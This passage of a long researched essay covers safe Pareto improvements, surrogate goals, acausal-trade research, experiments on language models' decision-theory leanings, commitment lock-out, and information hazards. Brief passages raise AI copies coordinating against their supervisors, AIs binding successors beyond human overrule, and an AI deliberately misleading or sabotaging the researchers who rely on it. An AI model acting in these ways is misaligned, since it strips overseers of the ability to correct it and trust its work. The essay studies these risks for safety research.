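DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. The AI in the example meets this condition because it demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part. Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. The AI does not meet this condition, because it would have stayed flexible if it had known this.

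A researcher who examined objections to SPIs gives an example where this difference matters. Armed bandits stop a merchant's caravan. If the caravan gives in, each side gets 3, and if it resists, each gets −2. Under an SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. If it still gives in, each side gets 4. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits does better by ordering the caravan to resist, which gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1. Given that order, the bandits are still better off unarmed, since they would get −2 in an armed fight, but they would have done even better if the merchant had never heard of SPIs.

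Participation independence therefore gives the bandits a reason to join, but it doesn't protect them from a merchant who has planned around the SPI. Foreknowledge independence would protect them, but it is much harder to ensure. It can fail even if nobody cheats, since people might come to prefer tougher negotiators over the years because toughness has become less dangerous.

DiGiovanni does not know whether agents would insist on foreknowledge independence. If they would, an AI may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands still has something to lose. This is one way early decisions could rule out SPIs later.

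Private information also makes surrogate goals harder to implement. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each possible threat is. Suppose Bob can't tell whether destroying his money would cost Alice $500 or $300. A sphere that costs her $490 to destroy would deflect her threat only if the true figure is $500. A $290 sphere would work in both cases, but if the true figure is $500, it would make her threat $210 cheaper to carry out, which strengthens her position.

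*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If the target would lose *T*, carrying out the threat would cost the threatener *C*, and *α* between 0 and 1 measures the threat's credibility, the solution is a payment of *α*(*T* − *C*)/2. With a fully credible threat, lowering *C* from $500 to $290 raises Bob's payment from $4,750 to $4,855. The $105 increase is small compared with the $10,000 being protected, but it would grow if Bob knew less about Alice and had to offer a much cheaper target.

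An AI that eagerly accepts an SPI, such as a simulated war in place of a real one, may also reveal that it fears the real war, and its rival might then demand more. An AI might therefore refuse an SPI that would benefit it, to appear tough. A simulation also needs accurate information about both sides' strength, which they may be trying to hide.

Finally, the parties may want different SPIs. In the desert example, a different set of instructions might let one country annex the territory peacefully whenever both demanded it. Only that country would prefer those instructions, so the two would have a new dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever SPI the other proposes, since any good one would remove the war. The minimum that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee is another partial answer. But the newer methods may make the problem worse. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's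 random games, payments tended to make choosing between SPIs harder, because players who can pay each other have more to disagree about.

### From proofs to practice

These papers are good evidence that the theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is tractable. Oesterheld and Conitzer's method requires delegates whose goals both sides can verify, while Sauerberg and Oesterheld's requires only that actions be visible. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that agents with expectations about each other can have reasons to take part. But no single result has all these advantages, and none of the four main papers tests an SPI on real AI systems.

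Only six people wrote those four papers. One of them, Nathaniel Sauerberg, is a doctoral student and former CLR summer fellow, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of his seminar, *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). By mid-2026, CLR had published an initial report on how current models handle commitments that could rule out SPIs, and was building a test of how well models reason about them. A lack of staff was holding up the rest of this work.

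The researcher with the caravan example asked DiGiovanni for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help if the research succeeds. The researcher had thought a great deal about SPIs but kept choosing other projects because they had found no good enough way to make progress. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important. He already had examples, such as the doomsday device, but they are too simple to show an AI company what to do differently.

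No AI company is known to have adopted an SPI. In April 2026, CLR was still planning a document explaining to technical staff at these companies why they should keep the option open, and its update that summer mentions no company agreeing to anything. The first requests would be modest. For example, a developer that forbids its AI to change its own values might be asked to make an exception for a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve it. Even this could be hard to get, because a company worried about misalignment has good reason to want a rule without exceptions.

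### The comparison with acausal research

Acausal research has achieved less. Thomas Larsen, who was distributing a grant budget on Manifund, gave money to the acausal safety team in about June 2025, after asking several people he trusted about the team and hearing only good things. But he wrote in a comment there that thinking about acausal interactions is extremely difficult, so "zero progress is somewhat likely". He was also unsure whether progress would do more good than harm. He still thought it good that some people were working on the subject, and about six months later he gave the team the rest of his budget because fewer people had donated than he expected.

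This is one funder's judgement, made before the team released its datasets of rated arguments. Those datasets are an achievement, but they measure how well language models reason, and a model can reason well about decision theory without being any safer from a distant agent. Acausal research has also produced proofs, such as one showing that a good predictor can take money from an agent that follows causal decision theory. But it has produced nothing comparable to an SPI, a specific change to an AI that provably leaves both sides better off under stated conditions.

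The two fields also differ in how well experiments can test them. Researchers could have two AI agents negotiate over money, give them a surrogate goal and see whether threats shift towards it. The result might not apply to far more capable systems, but it could expose a mistake in the theory. No experiment could show how a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal responds to what an AI does here. Tractability in one field is therefore weak evidence of tractability in the other, even though Oesterheld has been central to both.

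### What a theorem about ideal agents can establish

The SPI theorems show that agents who can't agree on a fair division can sometimes still avoid losses from conflict, which it was reasonable to doubt before this work. Developers can also use theorems to learn which conditions matter and need preserving, such as agents' ability to verify how others would have behaved.

It can't show that real AIs will meet those conditions. DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents, single combat and counting coup, a practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy. These customs suggest that people can sometimes replace a battle with something less destructive without a theorem. But an army whose champion had lost could still attack, and an AI that lost a simulated war could do the same unless something bound it to accept the result. The researcher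 with the caravan example suspects that SPIs may be a more precise version of informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. AIs might benefit more from SPIs than people do if they can make more credible commitments.

Even if SPIs work, research on them may not be needed now, since DiGiovanni himself expects advanced AIs to use them by default. Suppose AIs would do so in 90 per cent of the conflicts where an SPI could help. If research led to SPIs being used in one in twenty of the remaining conflicts, it would improve the outcome of one in 200 overall. That could still matter a great deal if the conflicts were large enough. But the figure depends on how developers and early AI systems behave, which the theorems don't cover.

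## Whether the work can be left to later AI systems

Advocates of this research and people who would defer it agree on much about later AI systems. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without any help, and the acausal safety team wants AI assistants to do much of its own research. The two sides disagree about whether people or early AI systems will do something irreversible before those later systems arrive.

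In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider which problems can wait for superintelligence. Roughly, a problem can't wait if it will arrive before superintelligent help does, or if the best chance to influence it will pass before then.

Much of the subject can wait by this standard. A meeting with aliens is probably hundreds of millions of years away, and an aligned superintelligence could study acausal trade for as long as it liked before trading with anyone. The acausal safety team replies on Manifund that acausal interactions might begin while AI systems are still fairly bad at decision theory. It shares its detailed case for urgency only on request, so most readers cannot judge how likely such early interactions are.

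It is more plausible that a chance to influence the outcome will disappear early. An early AI's successors might inherit its decision theory, commitments and philosophical attitudes, and advocates make a separate argument about each.

### A theory that preserves itself

If an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can choose how its successor will reason, it will judge each option by its causal effects. Suppose the successor could gain 20 units by cooperating with copies made of it later. It could also give up 10 units in a trade with a distant civilisation and receive 30 in return if the two sides' choices are connected. The table shows what the original AI expects to gain from three possible successors under CDT and under evidential decision theory (EDT).

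| Successor | Expected gain under CDT | Expected gain under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates only with later copies | 20 | 20 |
| Cooperates with later copies and distant agents | 10 | 40 |

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) builds a successor that cooperates only with later copies of itself. The AI counts the gain from this cooperation because its design causes the copies to cooperate, but nothing it builds can cause a distant civilisation to do anything. The successor's decision theory is called son-of-CDT. The successor would judge its own successors in the same way, so each generation could be far more intelligent than the last without finding a reason to trade with distant civilisations.

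The team acknowledges that an AI following another decision theory also preserves that theory. Under EDT, the AI in the table builds the successor that also trades with distant agents. Someone who thinks EDT is the mistake therefore has just as much reason to worry about which theory AI systems start with.

The table shows that the AI has no incentive to change its decision theory, but an argument might still persuade it to. Philosophers who give up CDT usually do so for that reason, not because CDT recommends it. An AI that gave EDT even a modest probability might also cooperate because so much is at stake if EDT is right, as "The Evidentialist's Wager" recommends. The danger is greatest if an AI regards its decision theory as settled and deliberately builds it into its successors.

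CDT could also spread through people. The team expects early AI systems to strongly influence what humanity thinks about decision theory, because most people know little about it and can ask a language model much more easily than an expert. An AI inclined towards CDT might persuade its users, who would then have less reason to correct the next AI. This would probably be easier to reverse, since people could keep debating the question as long as they were in charge.

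### What current models favour

The team thought it plausible that AI systems would lean towards causal decision theory (CDT) when it mattered. In most published tests so far, the more capable models have leaned away from it.

Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench in December 2024 and found that models that did better on its knowledge questions were more likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT recommends. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, models with higher scores on general tests were also more likely to do this. In an informal test in June 2025, every model took only the closed box.

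As the post's title indicates, the major models of early 2026 also took one box, but they chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, as in the chewing gum example, a gene causes both the habit and the disease. The models therefore don't seem to act on every correlation.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. The tests may understate this. In one question, described in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more as CDT prescribes, and the model being tested has to say whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as an answer in favour of CDT, but someone could easily give that answer without accepting CDT.

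Models don't always act on such attitudes. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling each how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. They sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and they had switched completely by somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80 per cent but went back to defecting at higher levels. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

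Some of the cooperation had little basis. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. An AI that cooperates on such weak evidence could be easy to exploit.

The models do at least seem to respond to how closely another agent's choices match their own, not to whether that agent is a copy of them. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other's choices matched theirs. But different model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

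To cooperate safely with similar agents, an AI must also be able to predict which agents are similar. Chan's 2025 study tested prediction where the players' interests partly conflict. In a comment on another study, Chan notes that thinking about acausal decision theories seems to help some recent models avoid defecting against exact copies. But a model that simply expects other models to reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. An AI could therefore hold the attitudes the acausal safety team prefers and still do badly.

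These results weaken the claim that AI systems will end up with CDT by default, but they do not show that greater intelligence leads to sound decisions about acausal trade. Models that state similar opinions may behave quite differently, and nobody has tested them on a real trade with a distant agent.

### Training a model towards CDT

In 2025 the acausal safety team proposed training models on prisoner's dilemmas to see whether their general opinions would move towards causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

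The researchers wrote 32 descriptions of games in which the model plays against a copy of itself. In one, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each must either keep its price or cut it. In every game, a player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two. The model produced 16 answers to each description, and the researchers scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to give those that scored below it.

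Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each of these faces 11 cooperators among the other 15 answers and scores 2 × 11/15 − 1, or about 0.47. Each answer that defects faces 12 cooperators and scores 2 × 12/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes the model less likely to cooperate and more likely to defect. The same happens in any group that contains both kinds of answer, which pushes the model towards always defecting. Every answer then scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

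The training converged after 70 steps and changed the model's opinions as well as its play. When the researchers repeatedly asked it which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way, a net shift to CDT of about a third of the answers that had favoured EDT alone. The model never agreed before training that cooperating with a copy is irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20.

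Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not had this training, each favoured functional decision theory in all 100 attempts. An agent following that theory chooses as if it were deciding the output of a reasoning procedure that its copies and predictors share, so it usually cooperates with a copy.

The experiment shows that a developer could accidentally change an AI's general view of decision theory while training it for something else. But the researchers made the effect as easy to produce as they could, and they think AI companies are very unlikely to train their products on games this close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. More ordinary training with several agents might have a weaker effect, though companies may do far more of it.

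Companies also have commercial reasons to want their AI systems to work well together. If a company rewarded both players for their combined points, training would favour cooperation, because two cooperators would earn 2, a cooperator and a defector would earn 1, and two defectors would earn nothing. One commenter thought this would push models away from CDT. Another pointed out that son-of-CDT would satisfy the companies equally well, since it allows an AI to cooperate with other AI systems on Earth and ignore distant agents.

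One of DTBench's developers thinks the trend towards EDT is a sign that companies have not yet done much of the training that would reverse it. If so, the trend gives little assurance about the next few years.

The result counts against the view that an early leaning towards CDT would be permanent, though. Seventy steps of training were enough to change Kimi's opinions, so a little more training might change them back. Developers who monitor their models' attitudes can correct them while they control the training. They would lose that chance when AI systems began deciding how their successors reason and people could no longer overrule them.

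### Commitments that rule out later bargains

Unlike an attitude, a commitment may still bind an AI after the AI recognises that it was a mistake. A promise that any later AI could revoke would be of little use in bargaining, so the intelligence of later systems is no protection against a mistaken commitment.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways in which early decisions could lock out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In implementation lock-out, the AI can no longer adopt an SPI, for example because a war has killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal. In incentive lock-out, the AI can still adopt an SPI, but the other side no longer has a reason to take part, perhaps because the AI fixed its demands too early. Even if an SPI were still available, AIs might not use it until after a conflict had broken out.

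One reply is that a very capable AI would see the danger and avoid binding itself. One reader of DiGiovanni's agenda expects intelligent agents to bargain well without SPIs, by refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, a fair split is 50 each, and both get nothing if A refuses B's demand. If B demands 60 and A accepts with 80 per cent probability, B gets 48 units on average, so it would do better to ask for 50.

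DiGiovanni answers that this works only if B knows A's policy before choosing its demand. B might commit to demanding 60 before learning A's policy, because it expects A always to give in. If A then follows the policy above, which was meant to discourage that demand, both get nothing one time in five. Intelligence would help B predict A better, but only if B took the time to use it before committing.

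Lock-out therefore requires an AI that can bind its successors and does so before it has thought carefully. CLR plans to test current models for signs of this by checking whether a model endorses commitments that would prevent an SPI, fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or makes a high-stakes decision without looking into such options despite having the time and tools. It also plans to check whether the model understands what an SPI is. DiGiovanni wants to start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents.

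It can be hard to define failure on such a test, because an AI may have good reasons to refuse an SPI. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow for the tests and gives a rough account of which failures are unambiguously bad. He expects that such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how well the results would generalize to future systems.

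CLR also plans to test whether models do better after reading about SPIs. If the reading corrects their mistakes, companies could add the material to their training data at little expense, and most of the theory could wait. If models still make reckless commitments afterward, there would be more reason to work on the problem before they can make such commitments for real.

### Questions without an objective check

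An aligned AI that has made no binding commitments could still start out with poor philosophical attitudes. DiGiovanni defines "wisdom concepts" as ideas that help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake but that nobody can clearly verify as correct. His examples include decision theory, anthropics, how to set prior probabilities, how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of, and what makes a philosophical argument good.

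An AI's good record of forecasting events on Earth cannot confirm its estimate of how likely a distant civilisation is to make the same decision as the AI. DiGiovanni imagines two copies of an aligned AI trying to resolve this kind of doubt on their own. They consider asking more copies, but those would have the same attitudes. They also consider following an idealised version of their developers' views, but they don't know what idealising those views would involve.

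In another of his examples, an AI commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would have wanted. It defines wisdom partly by its current principles for setting prior probabilities. Later it concludes that it should not think in terms of prior probabilities at all, but its commitment still depends on them.

DiGiovanni concludes that the first AI systems people defer to must have the right starting attitudes, because those attitudes will eventually shape their successors' decisions. The systems could be good at mathematics and have no interest in seizing power but still lack those attitudes. Leaving the questions to digital copies of human minds might be better, but the results could depend on whose minds were copied, and competition could favour views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

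If nobody can check the answers, researchers today can't check theirs either, and they might make their mistakes permanent by teaching those answers to AI systems. The lack of a check is therefore a better reason to keep AI systems open to revision than to settle these questions early. DiGiovanni largely accepts this. He is interested in procedures that let an agent change its plans as its idea of a good plan improves, but he thinks it is unclear how to specify one well. He also leaves open how much of this work people should do in advance.

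AI systems with different starting attitudes might also come to agree through debate, even without an objective check. If they usually did, their starting attitudes would matter much less. The argument establishes only that superhuman ability at checkable tasks does not guarantee that attitudes will improve, not that they will persist.

### Checkable answers and philosophical judgement

Anthropic thinks AI models are typically worse at tasks when people can't check the answers by experiment or mathematics. On Manifund, the acausal safety team predicted that AI systems would by default remain worse at decision theory than at persuasion and prediction. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when he gave them a lot of background.

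Models do much better on decision theory questions that have definite answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent on DTBench's knowledge questions. According to Epoch AI, Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked every answer. A model with that score could still be a poor judge of which theory to follow.

The gap in AI systems' philosophical judgement is a reason to act now only if it lasts until those systems start making irreversible decisions. Advocates of early research fear that AI systems will be able to bind their successors, or fight a war, before anyone can trust their philosophical judgement. If that judgement becomes trustworthy first, people can leave the research until then at little risk. Current results cannot show which will happen first, but they suggest that skill at questions with definite answers is not enough to make waiting safe.

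### What would show that early attitudes last

Researchers could test more directly whether a leaning towards CDT persists. They could give a model the leaning, as in the Kimi experiment, and then put it through a company's normal training. They could also let the model write the training data or instructions for a successor, and compare that successor with one designed by an untreated model. The case for early work would be much stronger if the leaning survived several generations, while developers would have less to fear from a bad initial leaning if it disappeared within one.

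A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* wondered what would happen if someone told the trained model about its training. The model might conclude that the training had illegitimately influenced its preferences and abandon its new view. If it still preferred causal decision theory after learning about the training and considering the best objections, that would be a small example of the persistence the acausal safety team worries about.

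Researchers could also start several models with opposing attitudes and have them discuss decision theory at length. Agreement would weaken the argument from wisdom concepts, unless the models had simply yielded to the most persuasive one. To study lock-out, researchers could give AI agents the power to bind their successors and vary how much time the agents had to think. If more capable agents made as many reckless commitments under time pressure as weaker ones, it would be harder to argue that later systems will avoid the problem.

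Some of the necessary monitoring already exists. Epoch AI records how often each model's answers to DTBench's attitude questions match EDT. If the trend reversed as companies did more multi-agent training, that would be an early warning. But this evidence would come from systems that people can still retrain, and it might not apply to a superintelligence that controlled its own development.

### Preparing AI to do the research

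People could also spend the time before advanced AI arrives preparing AI systems to do this research. If AI assistants make researchers fifty times as productive within a few years, a year of theoretical work now would save only about a week of work later. Unless the theory is needed sooner, it makes more sense to work out now which decisions must stay open and how to tell whether an AI's reasoning deserves trust.

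CLR's agenda already divides the work this way. DiGiovanni wants people to study how SPIs could be locked out, since that may be urgent. He would leave AI assistants to answer other questions, such as which attitudes to decision theory would affect an AI's willingness to use SPIs.

CLR is building a benchmark of research tasks to find out what the assistants can do. In one kind of task, a model must find places where a long document uses an SPI concept carelessly. In another, it must tell important objections from superficially plausible ones. In a third, it must reproduce unpublished CLR results, so researchers can compare its work with an answer it is unlikely to have seen. DiGiovanni also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes.

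Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes several obstacles that would also apply here. People may be unable to evaluate an AI's work, and the AI might deliberately mislead them. There may also be too little data, or too little time and money to use the AI well even once it is good enough to do the research. DiGiovanni is less concerned about sabotage in research on SPIs, because a misaligned AI could benefit from them too.

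Evaluation is the hardest of these problems for conceptual work. One attempt at it is the acausal safety team's collection of rated arguments, which, according to Epoch AI, covers 560 positions and contains 2,140 expert ratings. A model scores higher the more closely its ratings correlate with the experts'. This is a sensible measure of skill if the experts are good judges, but a model could also score well by sharing their mistakes.

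Preparing AI systems therefore doesn't avoid the problem of starting attitudes, because someone must still decide which arguments count as good. But it has an advantage over teaching an AI a particular decision theory, because people who disagree about EDT and CDT can often agree that an argument contains a mistake. They can also correct ratings that they later find to be wrong.

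## Whether the research could do harm

Even if some of this research can't wait for later AI systems, it might leave the world worse off. When Thomas Larsen gave money to the acausal safety team, he wrote on Manifund that the work was "sign uncertain", meaning that progress might do more harm than good. He gave anyway, partly because he trusted the team to think carefully about the tradeoffs.

Researchers might learn or spread something that people would be better off not knowing. They might also change AI systems in ways that cause more conflict. Perhaps nobody can tell whether the long-term effects of such work are good or bad on balance.

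### When knowing more is a disadvantage

An information hazard is a risk that comes from finding or spreading true information. In bargaining, one side can lose because its opponent knows how much that side will find out.

In the example of the two AIs, each can lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units, and war is worth 25 to each. If B knows that A will look at B's demand before choosing its own, B can safely lock in 60, because A will then accept 40 to avoid a war. If A can't look, and B thinks there is an even chance that A has locked in a demand, locking in is worth 42.5 to B and staying flexible is worth 45. B therefore stays flexible, and A gets at least 50. So A loses at least 10 units by being able to look.

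This happens only because B knows that A will look. If A looked in secret, it would lose nothing. Similarly, reading about acausal trade could weaken a person's position only if some distant agent could predict what that person had learned and take advantage of it. This is very hard to imagine happening to a human reader, but less so for an advanced AI. DiGiovanni suggests that such an AI might refuse to use certain evidence about its trading partners in its decisions, because doing so could change the terms of the trade. He adds that this may also be a reason for people not to learn too much about the details.

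Ignorance can also do harm. Wars can start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is, and an AI that is poor at decision theory may lose money to anyone who can predict it. Knowing particular facts about distant agents therefore seems more hazardous than understanding bargaining in general.

Other information is dangerous because of who might use it. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning from the philosopher Simon Friederich that drawing attention to a catastrophic risk can show malicious people new ways to cause harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk has unpublished research on whether models become spiteful after training on games where one player's gain is always another's loss. If they do, that finding would be useful to AI companies, but also to anyone who wanted a spiteful AI.

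Published writing can also influence AI systems directly. The acausal safety team hopes to improve models by adding examples of good reasoning to their training text. Lurid discussions of threats could also enter that text and influence models.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known scare about acausal threats began in July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. A user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done enough to help create it. People who had never heard the argument would have nothing to fear, so the post seemed to endanger its own readers. Some people reportedly found it very distressing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for about five years. The ban helped make the idea famous as Roko's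 basilisk.

Critics concluded that the argument fails for much the same reasons as other acausal threats against humans: the AI would gain little by punishing people afterwards, and nobody could predict it well enough for its threats to influence them. One can also imagine a different AI that punishes people for helping the first, and there is no reason to obey one rather than the other. Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed the argument, but had objected to spreading an idea that resembled potentially dangerous ones and could benefit nobody.

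Critch has heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of someone they knew. He blames how people present the subject, especially their preoccupation with the worst imaginable trades, and he believes the subject contains no powerful information hazard that survives clear reasoning. These second-hand reports can't show how common the distress is. But an argument can frighten people even if it is wrong, so anyone writing about acausal threats has good reason to include the objections. Readers who find the subject upsetting can safely ignore it.

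### Firmer and softer AI systems

Research could also do harm by changing an AI exactly as the researchers intended. Suppose an opponent can demand 60 of the 100 units or settle for an even split. If the AI accepts the demand with probability *a*, the opponent can expect 60*a* + 25(1 − *a*) units from making it. This is more than the 50 units from an even split whenever *a* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

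The opponent will therefore make the larger demand if the AI accepts 90 per cent of the time, but not if the AI accepts only 60 per cent of the time and the opponent learns this before committing to a demand. The table shows what each policy is worth to the AI.

| | AI accepts 90% of the time | AI accepts 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent learns the policy first | 38.5 | 50 |
| Opponent has already committed to 60 | 38.5 | 34 |
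| Equal chance of either opponent | 38.5 | 42 |
| Chance of war with equal chance of either | 10% | 20% |

If the two kinds of opponent are equally common, the firmer policy is better for the AI but doubles the chance of war. The AI's owner might accept the added risk if war only wastes resources. Someone who fears that carrying out a threat would cause vast suffering might much prefer the softer policy. But the softer policy rewards opponents for making aggressive demands, which might encourage them to threaten others too. So a researcher may make an AI better at bargaining without knowing whether that reduces s-risks.

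Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are meant to avoid this choice by leaving demands unchanged and making a failure to agree less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls them "unusually robust". But an AI may demand more once conflict is less destructive, and CLR says it has been working out when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them. For example, if a developer announced that its AI would always accept a simulated war in place of a real one, rivals might raise their demands, and the developer might then withdraw the offer.

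### CLR's search for robust interventions

DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* distinguishes two ways an intervention can be robust, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention is outcome-robust if changing its target in the intended direction would be good. It is implementation-robust if it would change the target that way without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

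Preventing a misaligned AI from settling space, so that humans can settle it instead, may not be outcome-robust. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear which would be better, especially given the possibility of aliens and acausal trade. Other AI safety work may not be implementation-robust. It might make companies complacent and so increase the risk of an AI takeover, or make human extinction more likely from another cause, such as a war between great powers with new weapons.

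By these standards, SPIs look better than attempts to change an AI's decision theory. Nearly everyone would welcome making conflict less destructive, so the main doubt is whether a proposal to an AI company would achieve this. Moving AI systems towards evidential decision theory (EDT) could protect them from some kinds of exploitation, but it might expose them to others and could help copies of an AI coordinate against the people supervising them.

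Alignment research can backfire as well. In his beginner's guide, DiGiovanni warns that it could help malevolent people control powerful AI, and that an AI with nearly the right values might be worse than one indifferent to people. He mentions a minor accident at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid answers that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as it could. He concludes that alignment work is probably not robustly good for reducing s-risks, and that research on cooperation between AI systems is arguably more robust.

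He also compares narrow interventions with broad ones. Narrow interventions change fewer things, so they are usually less likely to backfire, but they depend more on a particular account of how the future will go. Broad ones can have surprising effects. For example, campaigns to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings might lead a future civilisation to create many more of them, some with miserable lives.

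CLR has developed tools for judging whether interventions, including its own work on personas and SPIs, would reduce or increase s-risks. Its plans for 2026 included identifying which events would show that it was time to act. This caution reduces the chance of a harmful intervention, but if CLR waits too long, AI systems may already have made the commitments it hoped to prevent.

### Whether anyone can tell which actions are good

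All of this assumes that careful people can estimate whether an intervention does more good than harm. Some philosophers argue that we are often clueless about this, because the indirect effects of our actions could be far larger than the effects we can foresee.

Kollin and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can buy mosquito nets, which save children from malaria, or grant wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives might increase the population, which could speed up economic growth or use up resources. The effects on later generations could be much larger than the immediate benefit.

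In an illustration by Kollin and colleagues, the nets do 10 units of good now and the wishes do 1. Later generations gain 50 units if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. If the donor pays for wishes, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent, so the expected total is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. If the donor pays for nets, the evidence only narrows this chance to between 30 and 80 per cent, so the expected total lies anywhere between 15 and −60. Kollin and colleagues say that a donor who cares equally about everyone affected may choose either, because which option is better depends on which reasonable probability is used.

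DiGiovanni thinks the difficulty goes deeper because we are unaware of many possible consequences and so can't assign them probabilities at all. He argues that to prefer one action on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to consider everything relevant, would judge its total consequences better. If our understanding is too coarse, we can't say what that idealised self would think. He believes our understanding of effects across the whole cosmos is that coarse, partly because people keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

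DiGiovanni argues that we have no reason to expect the unknown benefits and harms to cancel out exactly. Learning of a new consequence should also change our beliefs about the ones we haven't discovered, and it is often unclear in which direction.

Research on acausal and alien conflict is very exposed to this objection, since nearly all its intended benefits are remote in time or space. But the objection applies equally to alignment research done for the sake of the far future. It doesn't show that alignment research, or even doing nothing, is better. DiGiovanni says the objection only removes impartial concern for all consequences as a reason to choose one option over another. People can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

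### Leaving out what we cannot judge

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, a way to choose despite cluelessness. In the version they prefer, a person looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom it is clear which option is better, and chooses what is best for them. In the donation example, that group is the child who might get malaria and the child who might get a wish. For those two together, the nets are worth 10 and the wishes 1, so the donor should buy nets. Adding later generations would make the comparison unclear, so the donor leaves them out.

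People usually know more about how to help others in the near future than in the distant future, so bracketing tends to favour near-term causes such as preventing malaria. Jesse Clifton, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests that it could also justify ignoring acausal effects on distant parts of the cosmos. That would remove much of the reason for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The worry that an AI could be tricked into giving up humanity's resources would remain, though the effects of that mistake might also be too remote to judge.

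Conflict between AI systems on Earth could affect people alive today. One reader of Clifton's summary pointed out that AI might soon kill many of the people who receive mosquito nets, so bracketing might favour AI safety over buying nets. DiGiovanni replied that one would still need a particular intervention that lowers the risk and does more good for the money than the best work on animal welfare. Research on SPIs would have to pass the same test, but it is more likely to do so than research on a war hundreds of millions of years away.

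One problem with bracketing is that the best option can differ between the groups affected. In Clifton's example, eating less meat may spare farmed animals from suffering but leave more room for wild animals, which may suffer too. If it is clear what is best for each group but not for both together, bracketing gives no answer.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose that for one person, A is better than B by 1 unit and B is better than C by 1 unit, while the effects on a second person are unclear in both comparisons. Bracketing leaves out the second person, so A beats B and B beats C. But C could still be clearly better than A for the second person, by 8 to 10 units, and only 2 units worse for the first, so C beats A. Kollin and colleagues show that an agent can avoid losing value through such circles by choosing a whole plan at the start. Clifton says they are not fully convinced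 by bracketing, mainly because it is new and may have undiscovered faults.

### Replies to cluelessness

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that our ignorance is this severe. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives on average. Kollin and colleagues call this level of confidence unjustified.

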